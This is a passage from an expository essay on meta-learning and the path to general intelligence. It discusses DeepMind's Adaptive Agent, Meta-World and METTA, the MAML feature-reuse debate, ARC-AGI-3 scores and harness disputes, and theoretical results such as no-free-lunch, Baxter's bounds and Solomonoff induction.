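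The results are mixed for Byrnes and for Sutton and Javed too. People designed the transformer and the gradient descent that trains it, which fits Byrnes's comparison with source code. But these models generally work with fixed weights, and they already do more than one would expect if useful intelligence required constantly changing weights. The best model still failed at most of the projects, and we can't tell from the index whether lifelong learning would help with those.

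### Where narrow learners still make sense

A general-purpose model is a poor fit where there is little memory or power, where the connection is unreliable, or where the data should stay on the device. A narrow learner that adapts quickly can be a better choice there, and it may need very little machinery. Consider a wristband that estimates its wearer's usual resting pulse. Suppose that usual rates vary between people around a mean of 70 beats a minute, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a single reading differs from the wearer's usual rate with a standard deviation of 10. An outer loop can learn these three numbers from the records of many wearers. After $n$ readings with a mean of $\bar{x}$, the best estimate is

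$$\frac{n\bar{x} + 4\cdot 70}{n+4}.$$

The 4 is the ratio of the two variances, 100 to 25, so the device's information about other people counts as much as four readings. The table gives the typical error in beats per minute.

| Readings | Mean of the readings alone | With the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The prior more than halves the error after one reading and hardly matters after 32. This kind of meta-learning is most useful when each task provides little data but follows many similar tasks. Medicine has many such cases. A hospital may have only a handful of patients with a rare disease, or a few dozen images from a new scanner, but extensive data from related diseases and older scanners. A small learner is also easier to check before use, since a tester can try the wristband's formula on every plausible pulse but can't try a general-purpose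 model on every possible question.

The wristband is less accurate for patients who don't resemble the others. An endurance athlete might have a usual pulse of 40. After eight readings that average exactly 40, the wristband would still report 50, so a plain average of the readings would have been more accurate. Its makers could add more athletes to the training records, which would make the device rely on its readings sooner but slightly increase its errors for everyone else.

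## Do such learners adapt to unfamiliar kinds of task?

Like the wristband, every meta-learner has a prior that reflects its training tasks. Reaching general intelligence this way would require a prior broad enough to cope with tasks that nobody anticipated. Researchers have tested meta-learners on tasks at three distances from the training tasks, and it is easy to mistake success at one distance for success at another.

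For a robot that has practised on many doors, a door it has never seen is a new instance of a familiar family. A drawer belongs to a held-out family if the training included no drawers, and a chessboard would be an environment unlike anything in the training. ORBIT's test games were held-out families, although Mastermind had a close relative among the training games.

How many attempts the robot needs also matters, because a single score per task doesn't show whether it adapted. If it opens the drawer at the first attempt, it has transferred a skill and may have learned nothing new. It has adapted if it fails at first and then does better with each attempt.

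### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the RL² method on a far larger scale. The team trained its Adaptive Agent in XLand, a computer-generated 3D world that DeepMind had introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task in XLand combines a landscape with objects in it, a game that sets the goal, and sometimes other players. The agent sees through a first-person camera, receives a coded description of its goal, and earns reward only while the goal is satisfied.

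The 2023 version added production rules, which replace some objects with others. For example, one rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube and a new black cube appear. The designers could hide a whole rule from the agent, or just one of its objects or the relation that triggers it, so the agent often had to experiment. The system can express more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

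Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returned to its starting state, but the agent kept its memory. During training, the agent had one to six trials at each task before its memory was erased.

Memory of earlier trials lets an agent rule out combinations that failed. Suppose a task has four objects, exactly one of the six possible pairs produces the object the agent needs, and any other pair ruins the trial. An agent that forgets its earlier trials has a one-in-six chance of success in every trial. An agent that remembers them succeeds in trial $k$ with probability $k/6$, which is one half in the third trial and 1 in the sixth. The team therefore measured adaptation by the score in the last trial only, and compared runs with different numbers of trials.

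The agent's memory was a transformer that could look back over its recent experience. A plain recurrent network, the type used in RL², failed to adapt in this world when it had the same total size. Giving the recurrent network a way to look up its past states removed most of the difference in performance.

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so the team compared two automatic ways of choosing tasks. One method tested each new task with both the agent and a dummy player that never moves, and kept the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The other, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent only on those. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent earned and the best it could have earned. A newly sampled task replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive if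 its own regret was higher. The estimate used only the last trial, so a task stayed in the archive for as long as the agent still did badly on it after a chance to learn.

Both methods did much better than sampling tasks uniformly, and the archive did best, especially when the agent had many trials. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, though neither method was designed to select for complexity. This setup only partly achieves Clune's third pillar, since a machine picked the tasks but people had designed the world and the language of rules.

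The team also used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. For the first four billion steps of training, the large agent chose its own actions, but training pulled its action probabilities towards those a smaller teacher would have given in the same situation. The teacher, which the team had trained from scratch by the same method, had 23 million parameters in its transformer, and the largest agent had 265 million. Distillation shortened the large agent's slow early phase and helped it overcome the poor internal representations that networks pick up during that phase.

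### How it compared with people

The team tested the Adaptive Agent on 1,000 generated tasks that were absent from its training but came from the same distribution. Its score in a single trial matched that of a similar agent trained only on single trials, so learning to explore had not worsened its first attempt, as it had for LaMer's model on Minesweeper. With more trials, the agent improved on over 80% of the tasks, and it continued to improve up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as it had in training. A version that trained with a partner adapted on almost 90% of its test tasks, and pairs of agents worked out how to divide the labour.

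People also played 30 handwritten single-player tasks. Both the people and the agent improved with practice, and the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as theirs, mostly in the early trials. Thirteen trials take under nine minutes, which is the basis for the claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale. The players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence about the speed of improvement than about the level reached. The outer loop was far slower, training the single-player agent for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play at normal speed.

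People solved a few tasks that the agent could not. One was Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. The agent also solved a few tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required fine control.

Larger transformers scored higher, over a range from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and so did agents with longer memories. Both gains grew with the number of trials, so scaling up improved adaptation more than it improved the first attempt. The gains were also larger at the 20th percentile of the test tasks than at the median, which means that scaling helped most on tasks where the agent was weak. However, when the team took computation into account, the largest model was not always the best choice.

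The third improvement came from a larger pool of training tasks. An agent that could train on 25 billion tasks did better than one limited to 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool of tasks. The smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, while the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so the number of tasks overstates how varied they are. The team also found that a pool of simple tasks could limit the benefit of a larger model.

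These results are strong evidence that a learned inner loop can handle new instances within a very large family of tasks, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar families. The hand-written tasks covered many kinds of behaviour, but they used the same controls, objects and rule language as the training tasks. The agent failed on Spacer Tool, which required an idea that was almost missing from training.

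In later work, Hoppmann and Scholz treat the agent as the culmination of the line of work from MAML and RL², and as an example of a large generalist agent. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues built XLand-MiniGrid, an open grid world that has similar production rules and that other groups have the resources to run. Other researchers looked for inner loops that can handle longer experience, or started from a pretrained language model, as ORBIT does.

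### Robot tasks from families the learner never met

Meta-World, which Yu, Quillen and colleagues published in 2020, tests more directly whether an agent can handle families of tasks it didn't train on. It contains 50 families of simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a window or pushing a block. In the version called ML10, an agent trains on ten families and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five.

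*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50% on the held-out families of both versions. Its agent outperformed seven earlier methods, including MAML and RL², by up to about 40 percentage points on held-out families and by a wide margin on new instances of the families it trained on. All the methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

METTA has two inner loops that run at different speeds. The faster one uses the design from *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, with a small model inside the network that trains as the agent acts. If $\mathcal{M}$ stands for the small model's parameters and $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the function it computes, each step applies

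$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac12 \big\| f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \big\|^2.$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned summaries of the agent's latest experience, and the small model learns to predict one from the other. The outer loop learns how to produce these summaries, what step size $\eta_t$ to use, and the initial state of $\mathcal{M}$. At the end of an episode, METTA discards $\mathcal{M}$ but keeps one summary of the episode. The slower inner loop selects the relevant episode summaries, so the agent can draw on many episodes without reprocessing every step.

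The gap between METTA and the older methods may partly reflect tuning, since Najar and colleagues ran the older methods with their default settings. Each version also has only five held-out families, so each family accounts for 20 percentage points. A rate just above 50% could mean that the agent half-learned all five, or that it mastered two or three and failed at the rest.

Some of the held-out families also resemble the training families. ML10's training includes opening a door and closing a drawer, and its test includes closing a door and opening a drawer. A robot that can grip and move a handle has already learned much of what these test tasks require. Pulling a lever, another of the five held-out families, is less familiar. What counts as a new family rather than a new instance of an old one depends on who drew up the list. This is the difficulty Ngo raised about where one task ends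 and another begins.

Najar and colleagues also switched off parts of METTA to see which ones mattered. When they stopped the small model from learning during use, success on ML10's held-out families hardly changed. When they removed the summaries of earlier episodes, success stayed at around 30%. The agent could thus still do more than half as well without information from earlier episodes, which suggests that much of the success came from skills already present after training. Most of the rest came from the summaries. They credit the small model's online learning with helping METTA on new families, but this experiment gives little support for that on ML10.

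The reason is probably that the agent in ML10 can see where the goal is, so it mainly has to identify which kind of task it faces. Online learning made a large difference in another test, where the robot had to push an object to a goal it couldn't see. An agent without online learning did much worse in the first episode and still hadn't caught up after 25.

The difference was also large in a maze that gave a reward only at the goal. The test mazes had new start and goal positions, so they were new instances of a familiar kind of task. The table compares METTA with two transformer-based methods partway through training.

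| Method | Share of maze visited | Overlap between successive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

TrMRL had ten episodes in which to search, but an overlap of 1.00 means that it visited exactly the same places in every one. METTA explored more widely and reached the goal sooner, although its routes still overlapped a good deal.

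Several other changes to METTA barely affected success on the training families but lowered it on the held-out ones, so success on familiar tasks was a poor guide to which design would generalise. For example, when Najar and colleagues replaced the fast memory with either of two other common types, the agent still learned the training tasks well but did much worse on held-out families.

### Learning something new or reusing features

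The result with METTA's online learning has a precedent in an older dispute about MAML. MAML's good results with few examples suggested that its outer loop had found a starting point from which the whole network could change quickly. In 2019, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues asked in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* how much of the network had to change.

An image classifier has a body, which turns pixels into features such as the shape of an ear, and a final layer, or head, which turns features into labels. The standard tests reassign the labels for each task, so cats may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next. The head therefore has to change even if the features are already perfect. Raghu and colleagues trained networks with MAML, then froze the body while the networks adapted to new tasks, and accuracy barely fell. They also found that the features hardly changed when the body was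 free to adapt.

They also removed the inner loop from the body during training, so that only the head adapted to each task. This simpler method did about as well as MAML. For classification, they could discard the head after training and label each new picture by comparing its features with those of the few labelled examples. So on these benchmarks the outer loop had mainly learned good features, which ordinary training on many classes can also produce.

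*BOIL*, a 2021 reply, froze the head and let the inner loop change only the body, so the network had to change its features to succeed. It did better than MAML, especially when the test images came from a different kind of dataset than the training images. This fits the idea that features need to change when the new task is less familiar.

In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, also from 2021, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo constructed artificial tasks on which MAML reused its features much less. They suggested that the usual benchmarks may lack the variety that meta-learning needs. But they also found that more adaptation steps did not reliably change the features much or improve performance, even on these tasks.

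The 2019 result therefore applies to a particular combination of method and benchmark, and it doesn't show that learned inner loops never learn. But it does mean that a high score on new classes of picture is weak evidence of learning. Reusing features is useful, and people do it too, since someone learning to recognise a new animal doesn't have to learn to see again. But reuse stops helping when a new task needs features that earlier tasks never required, as Spacer Tool did for the Adaptive Agent.

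### Games without instructions

Withholding the rules can test learning more directly. ARC-AGI-3, launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, does this with turn-based games that players have to work out by playing. The earlier ARC puzzles, on which researchers have tried small designs such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, show the solver examples of a pattern to complete.

At each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The games require only what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, and its staff tested the games on people to adjust their difficulty. Some games are public, but official scores for leading models come from a semi-private set. ARC Prize (2026) says that hiding games prevents an agent from memorising the answers.

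The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time, then combines the results over all games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. An agent that solved every level by trying every move would score much less. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the games, but a person who took more actions than the baseline on some levels would still score below 100%.

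The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves more of the model's memory. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

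The table adds the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and sends back its actions. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condenses that reasoning when it grows too long.

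Nine months after the launch, the best models learn these games in about as many actions as people do, provided they can keep what they have already worked out. The games are a much harder test of adaptation than ML10, and the models' makers had not built them specifically for such games. The result supports the view that broad training can produce a capable inner loop.

### What the scores measure

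The gap between the two columns started a dispute over what counts as part of the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could retain its reasoning and condense old context. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. According to The Decoder, the official set-up had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

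Both positions are reasonable. The standard harness is better for ranking models under the same conditions, but the adapter is more informative about whether a model can learn a game, because in-context learning takes place in the model's memory. RL² would also have failed in its mazes if someone had erased most of its memory after every step. The adapter supplies no strategy or facts about the game.

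GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this reading. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum. More thought probably helped the model reconstruct the reasoning it had lost, and it had little to reconstruct when the adapter preserved that reasoning. The standard run at maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model finished games in fewer actions.

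Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model first decide which parts of the grid are objects, then write the game's rules as a program. The model tests the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official set-up. A combination of two Claude models reached about 99%.

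Schema's scores are somewhat inflated, because its makers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But retries are unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 95%. Sol's weights were the same in both cases, so it could already carry out every step of this procedure but lacked the memory or the habit. People supplied the habit by writing part of the inner loop, much as Byrnes expects people to write learning algorithms.

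By September, GPT-6 Astra was, without being told to, using part of the method built into Schema's harness. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. A score from one date therefore can't show how much scaffolding a learner will always need.

Smaller models still benefit from a good deal of human design. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in ARC Prize's competition, which requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. The agent, based on an open Qwen model, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which survive when its context fills up. Its weights do not change in response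 to the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the same part of the competition with 72.56% and that its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

The other possible explanation for a high score is broad knowledge. The games require no facts about history or chemistry, but a player needs fewer experiments if they know that keys tend to open doors, or that a shrinking bar usually means time is running out. A leading model has been trained on text about thousands of games and has written a lot of code, so it may be recognising familiar mechanics in a new combination more than learning new ones. People do this too, and the human baseline comes from adults with years of experience of games and objects.

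The format has also become familiar since March, when it was new to every model. Anyone can now study the public games and build similar ones for training. Hidden games protect the test against memorised solutions, but not against practice on similar games. For a model that had such practice, a hidden game is more like a new example of a familiar kind of task than an unfamiliar kind of task. The scores can't show how much of the rise since March came from such practice and how much from more general improvement.

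Chollet would want to count that practice. The ARC-AGI-3 score partly reflects how much new information an agent needed, since an agent that takes fewer actions has usually needed less information from the game. But the score leaves out the knowledge the agent started with, which Chollet's own measure would count against the agent.

Even so, knowledge alone can't explain these results. An agent cannot know in advance which of several plausible rules a hidden game follows, so it has to discover the rule by acting and use what it learns. Gemini 4 Argon's drop from 97.5% to 49.8% when it lost its earlier reasoning also suggests that much of its success depended on what it had worked out during play. But some of that drop may come from lost plans, since a player who forgets a ten-move plan after the first move has to work it out again even if the rules are obvious.

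A cleaner experiment would alter the games to contradict common conventions. For example, keys could lock doors instead of opening them, and touching the apparent enemy could be the only way to win. A player that relies on recognition would start badly and recover slowly. An efficient learner would also start badly, but it should need few extra actions and lose almost nothing on later levels with the same rules. Comparing these games with ordinary versions of equal difficulty would show how much of an agent's efficiency depends on its prior being right.

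## What theory promises and what it rules out

In a game where keys lock doors, a player who expects keys to open them can do worse than a novice. The no-free-lunch theorem (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) generalizes this point. No learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

Suppose a lamp shines red or green once a day for four days, giving 16 possible sequences. Whatever the colours on the first three days, exactly two sequences fit them, one ending in red and one in green. After three greens, a prediction of either colour is therefore right in one of the two cases. If every possible world counts equally, experience with other lamps doesn't help. Even if a thousand earlier lamps never changed colour, the next lamp changes on the fourth day in half of the remaining possible worlds, so an outer loop has nothing to learn from the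 earlier lamps.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks, stated or not. That conclusion is sound, and it means that a learner's advantage always comes from structure that its tasks share. It doesn't rule out general intelligence in the sense of doing well on a wide range of tasks.

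Real tasks do share structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the real world contains. Nearly all possible sequences are patternless, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one binary sequence in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. Photographs, speech and computer code usually compress by much more than that, so they belong to the tiny minority of sequences with patterns.

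A predictor can also bet on order and lose little if the data turn out to be random. The mixed coin predictor lost at most one bit by dividing its prior between two sources. An ideal predictor that divides its prior equally among 1,000 kinds of source, one of them pure noise, loses at most about ten bits on any of them, however long the sequence. So the theorem doesn't rule out a very broad learner. The harder problems are finding the right prior and computing with it.

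### Baxter's bounds

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter worked out how much data it takes to learn a prior. He gives the example of recognising handwritten characters. A first stage that removes small rotations from the images helps with every character, so a system could learn this stage from some characters and use it for others.

In Baxter's model, an inner loop picks a rule from a limited set, called a hypothesis space. If the set is too large, the inner loop needs many examples to choose well, and if it is too small, it may contain no good rule. The outer loop therefore looks for a set that suits the whole task distribution. In a neural network, this can mean learning features that all tasks share, with a small separate head for each task. For this case, the number of examples required per task grows no faster than

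$$a + \frac{b}{n},$$

apart from constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of training tasks, $a$ reflects how many examples a task needs when the right features are already known, and $b$ measures how complex the possible sets of features are.

If $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 10,000, one task on its own needs about 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 120, and with 10,000 tasks, each needs 21. Examples from every task help find the shared features, so learning 100 tasks together takes 12,000 examples in total, while learning them separately would take about a million. With enough training tasks, on the order of $b$, the features will probably also suit a new task, which then needs only about $a$ examples.

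The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Even then, it covers only average performance across tasks, and *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) notes that performance on some tasks may be very bad. If the average error is 2%, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 20%. The learner could also fail completely on a family that makes up 1% of the tasks, which would add only one percentage point to the average error.

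Someone also has to choose the collection of hypothesis spaces that the outer loop searches. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* calls this choice the hyper-bias and argues that it is often far easier to get right than the bias. For instance, choosing the size of a network is easier than designing its features. A third loop could learn the hyper-bias, but it would need its own data.

### Why families count for more than tasks

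For a third level, one unit of data is a whole family of tasks. Suppose every task has a best setting, such as a step size, and the top level wants to know the average best setting over all families. Each family's own average differs from the overall average with a variance of 1, and each task differs from its family's average with a variance of 1. If a learner averages the best settings of $N$ tasks, spread evenly over $F$ families, the variance of its estimate is

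$$\frac{1}{F} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

| Families | Tasks in total | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.011 |

With only five families, using ten times as many tasks barely improves the estimate of what families are like in general, though it does help the middle level, which learns what is typical within each family. A single task from each of 100 families gives an estimate with a tenth of the variance of one based on 10,000 tasks from five families.

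The top level also has to learn how much families differ, because this determines how much a learner should rely on its prior in a new family. The same problem arose with the wristband and people's pulses. If the differences follow a bell curve, an estimate of their variance is typically off by about 70% with five families and about 14% with 100.

Most experiments on unfamiliar families, such as those with ORBIT, ML10 and LatentGym, used three to ten training families. Weak transfer is expected with so few, so it is poor evidence that a further level can't work. The Adaptive Agent trained on billions of tasks, but they all came from one simulated world, so at the highest level they resemble a single family.

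The calculation assumes that the families are random draws from the population that matters. In practice, researchers pick families that are easy to simulate. Training on a hundred kinds of tabletop task for a robot arm would still teach the top level little that applies to chess.

### How varied the training must be

A network can reach a low average error either by learning a method or by memorising its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem where these two strategies give different answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A transformer receives a series of examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and must predict the next target. The researchers drew a limited number of lists at random, trained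 the transformer only on those tasks, and tested it on new ones.

They compared it with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the current task is among the training tasks. It averages their lists, giving more weight to lists that fit the examples so far. The other is ridge regression, which is ideal if the eight numbers could be anything drawn from a bell curve:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

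Here $X$ holds the inputs so far, $y$ holds their targets, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

The predictor that recalls old tasks has the lowest possible training loss. On Ortega and colleagues' Bayesian account, a perfectly trained network should therefore only recall old tasks, just as the narrow coin predictor could never go above 0.75.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did behave this way, and it did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks made the network recall them more faithfully, but above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. Its predictions on new tasks became nearly ideal even though a solution with lower training loss existed. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training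 process makes the network less likely to memorise.

This is good news for broad training, because real training sets are always limited. The threshold also rose only roughly in proportion to the length of the list, to about 32,000 tasks for 16 numbers and 65,000 for 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. But the new tasks were still regression problems drawn from the same bell curve, so they were new examples of a familiar kind of task.

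A much smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. A network with more capacity can memorise more tasks, so it may need more variety before it learns a method. This fits the Adaptive Agent's results, where the larger network gained more from a larger pool of tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether the change is permanent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers above the threshold kept moving towards the memorising solution, in some cases faster than towards the general one, and it expects memorisation to prevail eventually in all the settings it examined. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that a network never memorises above a critical diversity. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer four times as long and the threshold did not move, but no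 finite experiment can rule out a slower drift. In the mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls throughout if there are many.

The threshold varies widely between models. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places it where the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions, for a simplified form of the transformer's attention mechanism. For lists of eight numbers, that would be eight tasks, about two thousand times fewer than the full transformer needed. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the analysis to non-linear problems. More varied training again narrowed the gap between old and new tasks, but one of the paper's two types of learner became less accurate on the old ones.

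Nobody can yet use these results to calculate how much variety a language model needs. As Raventós and colleagues note, it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them.

Even a large number of tasks is not enough if they are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each regression task as a direction, or a point on a sphere. It trains transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tests them on tasks near the opposite pole. The transformers succeeded once the training region extended about 120 degrees from its pole, regardless of the number of dimensions. On an ordinary globe, that region would cover three quarters of the surface. More tasks from a small region would not have met this condition, just as more tasks from the same five families hardly help the top level.

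### Training on random programs

If coverage matters this much, one could try to cover everything a computer can generate. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that does this. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and updates by Bayes' rule. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments in a similar way.

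If some program of $N$ bits generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than $N$ mistakes and then predicts perfectly. For a random source $\mu$ that a program can describe, its predictions $M$ satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{x}\big(M(x \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source. The sum runs over an endless sequence but has a finite limit, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the prior favours sequences with short programs. However, no computer can run the predictor. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some of them run forever without producing anything.

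*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes training ordinary neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the output, which was at most 256 symbols long. If the limits on program length, running time and output grew without end, and training always found the best solution, the networks would converge on a version of Solomonoff's predictor. The researchers call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

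They also trained networks on two other sources of data. One consisted of random processes in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An ideal predictor for these is known and computable, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it. The other source was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, on which the largest transformer did best. Larger networks did better on all three sources. But when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length, the transformers failed on the random processes and the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs did much better on the random processes. This is a serious shortfall, because a universal predictor would keep improving with more data.

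The best test of generality was transfer. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this evidence of reusable patterns. The result is weak evidence for a universal learner, because the gain was small and many of the tasks have short programs.

Random programs are an inefficient source of useful tasks. Training used 64 million sequences, about $2^{26}$. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a particular 36-bit program would appear about once in a thousand such training runs, and a chess program is far longer than that. A network can predict the output of a program without having been trained on that program, but it has to generalise from much simpler ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that designers can make some programs more likely without losing universality in the limit, as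 long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. They hope to favour programs relevant to people. Text written by people already has this advantage, as they note when comparing their method with language models.

### The cost of being slightly wrong

Real networks only approximate the ideal predictor, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this can increase prediction error. Suppose a network's average log loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits higher than the ideal. Averaged over the training distribution, its extra prediction error is at most proportional to $\eta$. But on a single task with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$. For the universal prior, this is about $\eta\,2^{K}$, where $K$ is the task's complexity in bits, so it doubles with each additional bit.

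For example, suppose we change an ideal predictor so that, after one unusual opening, it treats the next 1,000 binary symbols as coin flips. If this opening occurs in one of every million training sequences, the change adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss per sequence, so the flaw would be hard to detect in training. But on a task that always starts with that opening, all 1,000 predictions are useless every time.

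This worst case shows that a nearly perfect average can't rule out such flaws, but the proof doesn't imply that trained networks usually have them. Li and Teng also bounded the error when the task distribution changes. If no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the total error is at most proportional to $\log C + C\eta$. A task that becomes ten times as common therefore does limited harm, but there is no such guarantee for a task that was missing from the prior. They regard this as a reason to add synthetic data for important but rare task families.

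### What a capable agent must know

Other theorems assume an agent that already does well and show what it must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does, but has to assess the patients without experimenting on them. This requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

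Richens and Everitt proved a general version. Suppose an agent knows how its environment has changed, and its expected result stays within $\delta$ of the best possible after every change in a large class. An observer can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The proof mixes different changes in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent switches decisions. These switching points reveal the probabilities that link the variables. The model's errors shrink in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

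The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the environment. The agent's decision must also not affect the environment, which excludes most games and robot tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect that future proofs could drop this condition. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments where a variable never affects which decision is best.

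Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did cover agents that act on their environment. Their agent pursues many goals in one environment, and the model consists of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent always acts the same way in the same situation. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with

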